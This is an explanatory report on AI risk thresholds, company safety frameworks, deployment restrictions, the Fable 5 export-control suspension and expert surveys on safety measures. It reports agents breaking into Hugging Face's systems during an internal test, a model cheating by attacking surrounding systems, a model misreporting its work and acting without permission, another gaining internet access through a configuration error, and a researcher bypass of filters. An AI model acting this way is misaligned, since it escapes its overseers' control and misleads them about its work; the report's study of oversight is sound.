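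A rough estimate is enough when its whole plausible range falls on one side of the threshold. In the worked example the range falls on both sides, so someone has to decide whether it would be worse to hold back a safe model or to release a dangerous one. Better evidence would narrow the range, but deciding which mistake is worse is a value judgment.

Koessler and colleagues recommend that, for now, companies rely mainly on capability thresholds and use risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them. This is sensible given how poor the risk estimates are, although it lets a company easily explain away an inconvenient one. To guard against this, they suggest that a company that crosses a risk threshold might have to notify the regulator, who could have the power to veto the release. The company could also ask separate assessors to estimate each step of an attack, which would make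 it harder for any one of them to sway the overall estimate.

### What experts said about thresholds

In autumn 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 people to take part in a survey on these questions, and 166 did. Most of the invitations went to a network of AI policy experts run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly rich countries, and the rest to AI researchers. Participants rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published the results in August 2025 as *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*.

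They firmly rejected letting AI companies set thresholds alone (an average of −1.43) and also opposed leaving it to governments alone (−0.42). They were neutral about governments and companies doing it together (−0.03) and preferred panels that also included academics, civil society and the people affected (1.08). This fits with two of the statements they agreed with most, that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56) and that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54).

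Participants also supported using capability thresholds, risk thresholds and "red lines" (abilities that are unacceptable whatever the safeguards) for different purposes. They backed the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") principle for risks between the upper and lower limits (0.90).

Respondents were most divided on whether some thresholds should be based on training compute, which averaged 0.28. They were almost as divided on whether capability thresholds should determine when a company pauses development. The average was exactly zero for whether crossing a risk threshold should automatically block a release. Basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds had moderate support outside the private sector (0.70) but not within it (−0.08), so the companies that would have to use the method may be the least keen on it.

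These results are a useful guide to expert opinion on how to design thresholds, but they provide little evidence on whether experts want them, because the survey didn't include that question. Some answers are also hard to reconcile. Participants favoured one threshold for unacceptable risk and another for broadly acceptable risk, yet were neutral on whether there should be two tiers. Schuett had also co-written the 2024 proposal, although outside researchers reviewed the questions for bias.

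### The thresholds companies have set

In practice, the companies set their own thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, sets one threshold at a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Another is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The company would also consider that second threshold crossed if AI progress doubled in speed, probably because of automated research, and seemed likely to accelerate further. Doubling is a demanding test because yearly gains multiply. If better algorithms and more computing power normally make training nine times as effective in a year, two years' progress in one would make it 81 times as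 effective.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels. A model reaches "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the April 2025 framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, uses "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a severe risk. An internal body must approve a safety case before a wide release, according to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*.

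| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Main dangers covered | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, automated research | Biological and chemical harm, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research and loss of control |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by a safety group | An internal governance body |

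Anthropic has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, a surprising gap. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that the company's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown software flaws and wrote working attacks for them without human guidance.

None of these thresholds is a probability of harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer 0% on expressing its risk tolerance in numbers, because the developer referred only to abilities that "could cause severe public safety risks." Almost any powerful model could cause such risks, so a reader can't tell how much danger the developer would accept.

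Capability thresholds don't eliminate uncertainty either. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. A company in that position has to decide whether to treat a model that may have crossed the threshold as if it had, which again depends on which mistake it would rather make.

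### Pledges that depend on competitors

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In February 2026 the company replaced that commitment. It now separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it won't promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations if other companies don't.

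Anthropic still promises to delay development or release in two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. In a close race where some companies are careless, which seems to be the most likely situation, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" a pause.

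The company's reason is that the danger to society depends on all developers together. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the careless ones would set the pace, and those that stopped would lose their ability to do safety research and influence policy. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if a rival is less careful, but would first confirm that the overall risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. ConductAtlas reports that Google DeepMind acknowledges its security measures deliver their full benefit only if the rest of the industry adopts them too.

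In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally when a model approached a red line. One of its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost." The institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and its index takes into account whether companies endorsed its own statement on the subject. But its finding is hard to dispute for Anthropic, whose own policy describes the change.

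The companies' argument is reasonable, but it lets each company decide for itself whether its rivals' safeguards are good enough. As a check, Anthropic requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, to approve any decision that relies heavily on the risks other companies already pose. It has also promised to acknowledge when its own models pose significant risks, even if they add little to the industry's total.

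Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties, perhaps national regulators, ultimately decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate. Koessler and colleagues similarly regard regulators as the most legitimate people to set risk thresholds.

A company can still pause without having promised to. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic said it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably the model follows people's intentions and values. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei called the decision proactive rather than a response to an incident. He still opposes stopping AI development altogether because he thinks that authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first and that companies can build it safely. Anthropic's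 shares rose about 7% when the market opened, so the short delay evidently didn't alarm investors. The company could extend the pause in January if it isn't satisfied with its progress, and no outside body has to agree before training resumes.

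## What limits on deployment can follow from an assessment?

A developer that finds too much risk in a model can limit what it does or who can use it, rather than withhold it entirely. Anthropic, for example, sells one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.2 is available to anyone and blocks many requests about hacking and biology, while Claude Mythos 5.2 blocks fewer and is available only to organizations that Anthropic has vetted. Other limits are less strict or much stricter than these.

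### Limits on what a model will do

A use policy is the least restrictive limit. It forbids customers to use a model for purposes such as fraud or weapons, and it gives the company grounds to close an account. Honest users lose almost nothing, but the policy deters only people who would mind losing their account, and a fraudster can often open another.

Filters can block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic's filters are classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect such content and block the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless. These requests form a safety margin, so a user who gets slightly past the filter is unlikely to reach anything useful for an attack. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that the refusals would frustrate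 people.

The rarer dangerous requests are, the more harmless ones a filter blocks for each dangerous one it stops. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gets 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are dangerous. A filter that catches 99% of the dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones would stop 990 dangerous requests and about 100,000 harmless ones. Most of the harmless requests blocked would come from security staff and biologists, whose ordinary work resembles an attacker's. In other work, the loss in performance can be tiny. On a test of scientific research by AI agents, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 75.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

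Developers also train models to refuse. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into forbidden hacking work, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve succeeded, so OpenAI adds filters. A filter that misses 5% of attempts would reduce the share that succeed to about 0.4%. This assumes that tricks that fool the model are no more likely than others to fool the filter, which is optimistic.

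A company can release a model but withhold particular functions. OpenAI planned to give GPT-6 Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers at first, and then to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It also added monitors that stop the model when it seems to be exceeding its authority. The monitors reduce a harm that use policies don't address, since a model can exceed its authority while working for an honest customer. They also sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

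### Limits on who can use it

A company that checks identities can answer a hospital's security team and refuse a gang that wants to rob the hospital, even if both ask the same question about a software flaw. OpenAI's models refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it considers higher risk, and Anthropic lets security teams and life scientists apply for fuller access. Such checks stop criminals who can't pass as professionals. But users give up some privacy, and the checks can shut out students and independent researchers who have no employer to vouch for them. Customers who use Mythos must also, by default, let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days so that it can look for misuse.

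Anthropic went further in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names 11 outside launch partners, among them Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and all were to use the model for defence. Access cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, but Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits. It also gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

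Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June 2. The company then added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each organization had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. The company still ruled out a general release because, as far as it knew, no developer, itself included, had built strong enough safeguards. One week later it released Fable 5 to the public. Anthropic had said that safeguards needed to be both strong and precise, but Fable 5 sacrificed much of the precision by refusing a lot of harmless security work.

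Access to the less restricted version has since widened. By November, security teams and life scientists could apply to use Mythos 5.2, with prices starting at about a third of April's.

Staged deployment means releasing a model to a small group and widening access as evidence of safety grows. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the model went first to a limited set of organizations. Suppose a model deletes a user's files by mistake once in every 100,000 tasks. If 1,000 early users each give it 100 tasks, there is a 63% chance that at least one will see the fault, and the company can then fix it before millions of people are exposed. Other customers only have to wait longer for access. Early users reveal much less about misuse, because companies choose them for being trustworthy.

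### Delay

Delaying a model's release prevents all public harm from it during the delay, but also postpones all of its added benefits. OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level for hacking. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a leading developer had slowed one of its own models over cyber risk. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks to harden its research systems and extend its monitoring, partly because its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. It restarted a large training run on August 28, confirmed on September 1 that Astra had reached the Critical level, and released the model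 two days later. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reported that Anthropic had also paused some training because of rogue agents.

OpenAI used the time to build a test based on the Hugging Face incident. The test gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks, on which they could cheat by attacking the systems around them. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to cheat in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the test itself, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

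### Withdrawal: the Fable 5 suspension

Withdrawing a model does more damage than delaying its release, because customers have already built their work around it. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to cut off every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it shut off both models for everyone.

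The Commerce Department based its order on two grounds in export law, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a rule that lets the department require a licence when goods might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Both uses were new. The department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and its earlier opinions held that using software remotely was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

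The department normally issues such orders as private letters. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that it has often sent them to chip exporters, though never one this broad. On June 26 the department exempted certain trusted partners from the controls on Mythos 5. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, it lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Anthropic promised to give government testers early access to major new models and their safeguards, and to report significant bypasses quickly. Fable 5 returned on July 1, after 19 days.

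The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same code. If so, the bypass added almost no marginal risk. But Anthropic did that testing itself, and a senior official told Fox Business that the company had responded recklessly to the problem (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

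A few days' suspension while experts checked the report would have been defensible, since officials couldn't know at first how much more the bypass might expose. Export law was a poor tool because it restricts users by nationality rather than by what they might do. Under the order, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while Anthropic's Canadian engineers could not. The eventual fix was an improved filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms in routine coding.

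### Refusal to release

OpenAI announced on September 28, 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026), in the Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It wasn't always honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). NPR calls the decision a delay, but Zeff and Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, both report that OpenAI would not release the model.

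Restricting GPT-6.1 Astra to vetted customers would have done little about these faults, because they could harm even honest users. Customers lost the model's better writing and its greater ability to finish hard tasks unaided, but the loss was modest because they could still use GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI had separately paused training of its most advanced models the week before. One of its research models had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that training and internal use had resumed by October 23, with tighter security and no internet access for frontier training.

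### The European Commission's power to recall a model

OpenAI made these decisions voluntarily. Just Security suggests that, without broader safety rules, American officials may have few ways to compel an unwilling company other than one-off orders like the one to Anthropic.

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with its duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Roughly, withdrawal stops further supply, and recall also disables the model for people who already have it. A provider that doesn't comply with such a request faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

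The Commission can take smaller steps first. It can demand documents and, if they aren't enough, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an evaluation by issuing a formal alert. The AI Office may then discuss the problem with the provider, and if the provider offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding. It can order measures against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Article 93 doesn't repeat that condition for a recall, which has to be "necessary and appropriate". A recall would still have to be proportionate, so it would be hard to justify if a better filter would be enough.

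The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since 2 August 2026. It does not appear to have publicly ordered any restriction or recall by early December, but four months is too short to conclude that it won't. The procedure gives a company a much better chance to respond than Anthropic had in June, though it could leave a dangerous model on sale for weeks or months. An emergency power to suspend a model for a few days, with written reasons and a fixed end date, would address that delay.

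### Published weights

The Commission could use a recall to make a developer take down a model's published weights, but copies already downloaded would remain. Anyone with a copy can ignore the use policy, remove the filters and train away the refusals.

The developer therefore has to decide before publication whether the weights are safe to release. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed an open-weight model for the second time in four weeks to run more safety tests, because it couldn't retract the weights afterward, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch*. Before publishing the model that August, OpenAI trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that even this copy did not reach its "High" level. This was the right approach, because assessors of open weights should assume that someone will remove the safeguards.

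A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model has no suppressed knowledge for users to recover. This is more promising for virology than for hacking. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's skill at finding flaws to its general skill with software, which no developer would want to remove. A developer can also offer a model through its own servers for some months and publish the weights only if nothing serious goes wrong.

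Withholding a model's weights has drawbacks. Researchers can study an open model closely, and a hospital can run one without sending patients' records to anyone. Nobody can switch off an open model remotely, so a business that relied on one would have lost nothing on June 12.

Open models also limit what restrictions on closed ones can achieve. Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was one of the models that could reproduce Fable 5's exploit code. Moonshot has published the weights of its Kimi K2 models.

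### Models used only inside the company

Rules that apply on release may not cover a model that a company uses only internally. The AI Act's duties apply to general-purpose models on the EU market, and its recitals exclude models used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to serving customers and don't affect people's rights. California's SB 53 does require large frontier developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but it doesn't let officials stop that use.

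The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking an internal hacking test. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal coding agents and its main training runs, and did not cover every run in which a model could use tools. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

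Keeping a model inside the company prevents misuse by the public, but thieves can still steal the weights and the model can still act without permission. The model may have more opportunity to do damage inside the company than it would with customers, because staff use it on the company's own code, security systems and research. If it helps train its successor, a fault could spread to later models. A company that keeps a model internal for safety reasons therefore needs to limit the model's tools and network access, and the number of staff who can use it. If the model is dangerous enough, the company may have to stop using it altogether.

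### Does restricted access favour the powerful?

A company that uses its best model only internally keeps all the benefits for itself. Sharing the model with vetted partners spreads them further, but critics can still object that a few firms and governments gain an advantage over everyone else. For example, a large bank that can search its software for flaws with Mythos is safer than a small competitor that can't. Anthropic chose Glasswing's launch partners, which included some of the world's richest companies.

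Governments can also influence who gets early access. Mayer Brown reports that in June another developer released new models first to a small group of partners, at the US government's request, after telling the government who the partners were. Officials with a say over such lists could favour friendly companies, or use the models to find flaws to exploit rather than fix.

The main reply is that restricted access gives defenders time. On June 2 Anthropic said it expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. OpenAI also argues in its cybersecurity action plan that such abilities are unlikely to stay within a few American laboratories for long, and it wants trusted defenders to have wider access. When a partner fixes a flaw in a widely used program, the fix protects the millions of people who install the update, including those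 who never had access to the model. The argument is much weaker when a partner repairs only its own private systems.

The value of the extra time depends on how fast people can repair the flaws the model finds. Anthropic says that checking, reporting and fixing flaws is now the bottleneck. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that partners find 2,000 serious flaws a month and can fix 500. After six months they have found 12,000 and fixed 3,000, and attackers who then get a similar model can look for the other 9,000. Paying for more people to write and check repairs would help much more than doubling the number of partners who only search.

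The defenders' case justifies temporarily restricting hacking functions, especially when the public can use the rest of the model, as with Fable, but it doesn't justify letting a company decide indefinitely who gets access. Anthropic has moved in the right direction by accepting applications, but it still sets the conditions and decides who meets them. An independent body could publish the criteria and hear appeals from rejected applicants. A small clinic with no security staff would gain little even if its application succeeded, so its safety would still depend on how quickly its software suppliers fix the flaws they find.

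## Which safety measures do experts rank highest, and why?

Governments could require dozens of safety measures, including restricted access. In expert surveys since 2023 on which measures would help most, three have repeatedly ranked near the top: assessing a model's risks before release, third-party audits, and incident reporting. In a third-party audit, an independent body with access to non-public information examines a model or its developer's practices. In incident reporting, a developer tells an authority, or others who need to know, about a harm, a security breach or a near miss. Mandatory audits, however, ranked among the least promising policies when RAND asked experts which were desirable and feasible.

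### Agreement with almost everything in 2023

In spring 2023, Schuett and colleagues asked 92 experts what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) should do (*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, 2023). AGI is AI that matches or outdoes people at a wide range of mental tasks. Fifty-one experts replied, about half of them from the companies themselves, and rated 50 practices from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

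Seven practices each had the support of all but one respondent (98%). They included pre-deployment risk assessment, dangerous-capability evaluations, third-party audits, red-teaming, and safety restrictions on how people can use a model. Telling rival companies before deploying a powerful model ranked last, with an average score of 0.4. The next lowest scores went to holding back models far more capable than any existing one (0.6), letting other companies' researchers scrutinise a model (0.7), notifying a government (0.9), and notifying the people a model would harm (0.9).

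Even the lowest-ranked practice had a positive score. The average for all 50 practices was 1.39, and only 4.5% of the ratings expressed any disagreement. Half the respondents finished within 11 minutes, or roughly 15 seconds per practice, so few can have thought hard about costs. Because respondents approved of nearly everything, the ranking depends on small differences in how strongly they agreed. Pre-deployment assessment scored 1.9 and incident reporting 1.7, a gap that about ten people could create by answering "somewhat agree" instead of "strongly agree".

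The researchers suspected that their abstract wording had raised agreement, but they accepted this because they wanted a starting point for detailed standards. People can easily agree that a company should commission audits if nobody has said who chooses the auditor or what happens when a model fails. The researchers also didn't ask people for their reasons.

Company staff agreed with the practices more (1.54 on average) than academics (1.16) or people from nonprofits and think tanks (1.36). But they seem to have been less supportive of practices that would take some control away from their employers. They gave 0.5 to notifying a government before deployment, compared with 1.5 from academics, and 1.4 to pausing development when a model shows dangerous abilities, compared with 1.9 from everyone else. With so few people in each group, neither difference was statistically significant.

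Treating internal use of a model as carefully as a public release scored only 1.0, one of the weaker results. That score looks worse now, because three years later agents in an internal test broke into Hugging Face.

### Eight measures that stood out in 2024

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of experts. Of the 303 invited, 76 completed it, mostly in August 2024, and another 29 started but did not finish. Respondents judged whether each of 27 measures for models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors such as power and finance, damage to democratic processes, harmful discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. They also chose the ten measures they thought would work best together.

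The researchers used both sets of answers to pick eight priorities. In this table, each range runs from the risk area where the fewest experts agreed to the one where the most did.

| Measure | What it involves | Agreement that it would reduce risk |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting and security information sharing | Telling governments and others about harms, near misses and security threats | 70–91% |
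| Pre-deployment risk assessment | Looking for foreseeable misuse and dangerous abilities before release | 70–86% |
| Whistleblower protections | Letting staff report concerns without retaliation or gagging agreements | 66–75% |
| External assessment of testing | Having outsiders check how the company tests for dangerous abilities | 63–83% |
| Third-party audits before deployment | Having outsiders judge whether the model is safe | 62–87% |
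| Risk-focused governance | Setting up a board risk committee, a chief risk officer and internal auditors | 59–79% |
| Input and output filtering | Monitoring for dangerous requests and answers | 51–84% |
| Intolerable-risk thresholds | Having an outside body set red lines, and halting at once when a model crosses one | 51–78% |

Incident reporting had the highest agreement, but audits appeared most often in the experts' lists of ten, with almost two-thirds including them. The lists are probably the better guide because each expert had to leave out 17 of the 27 measures. All eight priorities appeared in more than 40% of the lists, but a measure would appear in 37% of them if experts chose at random (10 ÷ 27), so only measures well above 40%, such as audits, were clearly favoured.

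Uuk and colleagues also report that at least 97% of the experts considered each of the eight measures technically feasible. This figure includes everyone who did not tick a box marked "not feasible", even people with no firm view. Only 24 respondents wrote anything about feasibility.

Only six of the 76 respondents worked in industry, although companies would have to carry out the measures. Four-fifths came from universities and nonprofits, and AI safety was the most common speciality. Half of the study's authors worked for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence. People who study AI's dangers for a living are likely to see value in most precautions, though none of this makes the respondents wrong.

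### The reasons experts gave

The respondents explained their answers in about 120 pages of comments. The researchers used an AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to help find patterns in the comments and then checked the results by hand.

Respondents who favoured assessments and audits often said that these can catch a problem before it hurts anybody. This matters most when a release is hard to undo, as with published weights. But the respondents doubted that tests could catch everything. For example, a tester can ask a model for help with a pathogen, but the model's effect on elections may become visible only after millions of people have used it. Some also worried that a dangerous model that passes its tests may get less scrutiny afterwards.

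Several respondents worried that a company's own assessors would lean towards release. This worry helps explain the support for audits, outside checks on testing, and thresholds set by someone other than the developer. It also explains the doubts about internal committees. One respondent, who had seen such committees in finance, said they often did little good or were gamed by firms.

Independent evaluation is difficult because expertise is scarce outside the companies. Respondents questioned whether evaluation firms knew enough about subjects such as biological weapons, and several thought governments lacked the AI expertise to audit models themselves. Many of the tests also had no standard methods. Outsiders who know too little can be misled, and those who depend on the company for work may approve its models without proper scrutiny. Whistleblower protections avoid part of this difficulty,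 since employees already know what the company is doing. But several respondents were sceptical of these protections because employers in other industries had retaliated against whistleblowers.

Incident reporting appealed to the experts for a different reason: it lets people learn from near misses. Many compared it with aviation, where crews report dangerous events that ended harmlessly. For example, if the same fault occurred about once a year at each of five AI companies, and engineers had to see it three times to recognise a pattern, sharing reports would cut the time needed from about three years to about seven months.

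Incident reporting only works if companies report honestly, and a company that admits a near miss risks bad publicity or a fine. Respondents therefore wanted clear procedures and some incentive to report. One feared that officials would receive more reports than they could read. Others pointed out that it's hard to define an "incident" for harms that build up slowly, such as a loss of trust in the news.

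### How the ranking changes with the danger

Support for filtering ranged from 51% to 84% across the four risk areas, the widest range of any priority. The comments suggest this is because a filter can look for the genetic sequence of a virus or for code that resembles malware, but nobody can write a reliable filter for political influence or subtle bias. Thresholds are also much easier to set for weapons than for discrimination. Support for whistleblower protections varied least, probably because an employee can report almost any kind of wrongdoing.

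Lawmakers therefore shouldn't apply the same list of safety measures to every risk. A law on biological weapons could reasonably rely on filters, thresholds and limits on what a model can do. To address discrimination, several respondents preferred careful selection of training data and access for independent researchers, who could include members of the affected groups.

Three measures ranked near the bottom: identity checks on customers, "unlearning" techniques that try to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model, and giving regulators a company's safety cases. Experts also called these three infeasible most often, though the shares were small (9%, 8% and 7%). They thought that serious attackers would get around identity checks, and that people could restore what a model had supposedly unlearned. They feared that safety cases would become a box-checking exercise, with companies withholding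 the important parts as trade secrets.

The low rank of identity checks shows how quickly these opinions become outdated. Nobody in the 2023 survey by Schuett and colleagues opposed them, and by 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were vetting who could use their models' full hacking abilities. Identity checks may be worthwhile for a model that finds thousands of software flaws, even if they seem pointless for a chatbot that anyone can match.

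The ranking also depends on whom researchers ask. Before the main survey, Uuk and colleagues tried out a longer list on 15 people attending an AI safety conference in California. That group put intolerable-risk thresholds first, followed by spending more effort on safety relative to capabilities. The second of these did not make the final eight, and incident reporting was not in the conference group's top five. Its five lowest-rated measures were:

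- labels for AI-generated content
- restrictions on deepfakes
- requiring two people to approve critical decisions
- limiting access for users with a record of misuse
- ethics reviews

On the fourth, one participant remarked that it was "too easy to open new accounts".

### Why RAND's experts put mandatory audits near the bottom

*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026), published by RAND in March 2026, reports results that seem to contradict all this. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their views between rounds. In January and February 2025, 24 American experts on AI technology and policy considered 11 categories of law and policy that might encourage developers to prevent a catastrophe.

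The experts thought the most promising measures were incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. They thought the least promising were mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions on particular actors. They were unsure whether most categories of measures were desirable or feasible, and by the end they had grown more sceptical about the feasibility of most of them.

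Most of the conflict probably comes from the questions. Uuk and colleagues told their respondents to imagine that the law demanded each measure, that companies carried it out well, and that a capable regulator supervised them. RAND's experts had to judge whether a policy was desirable and whether it could happen at all. The difference can reverse a ranking, as a simple calculation shows:

expected reduction in risk = reduction if all goes well × chance of adoption × share of the effect that survives in practice

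Suppose, using invented figures, that mandatory audits would cut risk by 40% if all went well, but have a 10% chance of becoming law and would keep half of their effect. The expected reduction is 0.40 × 0.10 × 0.50, or 2%. Suppose also that a disclosure scheme would cut risk by only 10%, but has a 60% chance of adoption and would keep 70% of its effect. Its expected reduction is 4.2%. Someone who accepted these numbers would rank audits first in Uuk's survey and disclosure first in RAND's.

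Desirability ratings also make the two surveys harder to compare, because they can reflect costs. An expert may believe that audits would reduce risk and still think they'd cost too much or slow useful work. Uuk and colleagues warn that agreement in their survey doesn't mean support for adopting a measure. For example, most of their respondents thought that halting at red lines would reduce risk, but participants in the Oxford Martin survey were evenly divided on whether crossing a risk threshold should automatically block a release.

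The samples differed as well. RAND consulted only Americans and asked only about catastrophes, while a quarter of Uuk's respondents lived in the EU and about a fifth in Britain. RAND's experts also answered in the weeks when Vice President Vance was warning against excessive regulation, which may have affected their view of what was feasible. They thought comprehensive federal measures were unlikely for the next five to ten years and that decision-makers might do better with policies that don't need the federal government. California passed one such policy, SB 53, later that year.

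A charity deciding where to spend its money should care about the chance that a policy will be adopted, but a senator deciding how to vote should care much less, because her vote helps determine that chance. If experts call audits infeasible because they expect legislators to reject them, and legislators reject audits because experts call them infeasible, nobody learns whether audits are a good idea. Uuk's question is closer to the right one for a legislature that is ready to act, provided that the legislature also works out who will do the audits and what they will cost.

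The two studies differ less on disclosure. RAND's experts favoured well-designed disclosure programmes and legal protection for researchers who look for flaws, and Uuk's respondents rated incident reporting highest. Both people who assumed a competent regulator and people who didn't expect one supported disclosure.

### The tests that auditors would need

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked researchers which technical problems most deserved funding. The lead author works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The team invited 515 people between December 2024 and March 2025, and 53 replied. Respondents rated research areas from 1 to 5 on whether solving the area's problems would greatly reduce the risk of severe harm, and on whether $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. The team then multiplied the two averages to give each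 area a score out of 25.

Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow ranked first, with a score of 21.25. Tests of whether models can help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons ranked second (20.22), followed by tests for deception and related behaviour (20.19), monitoring of AI agents (19.70), and tests of hacking ability (19.13). Six of the top ten areas involved better evaluations of dangerous capabilities, so the researchers who build these tests think the tests need a lot more work. This supports the doubts Uuk's respondents had about standard methods.

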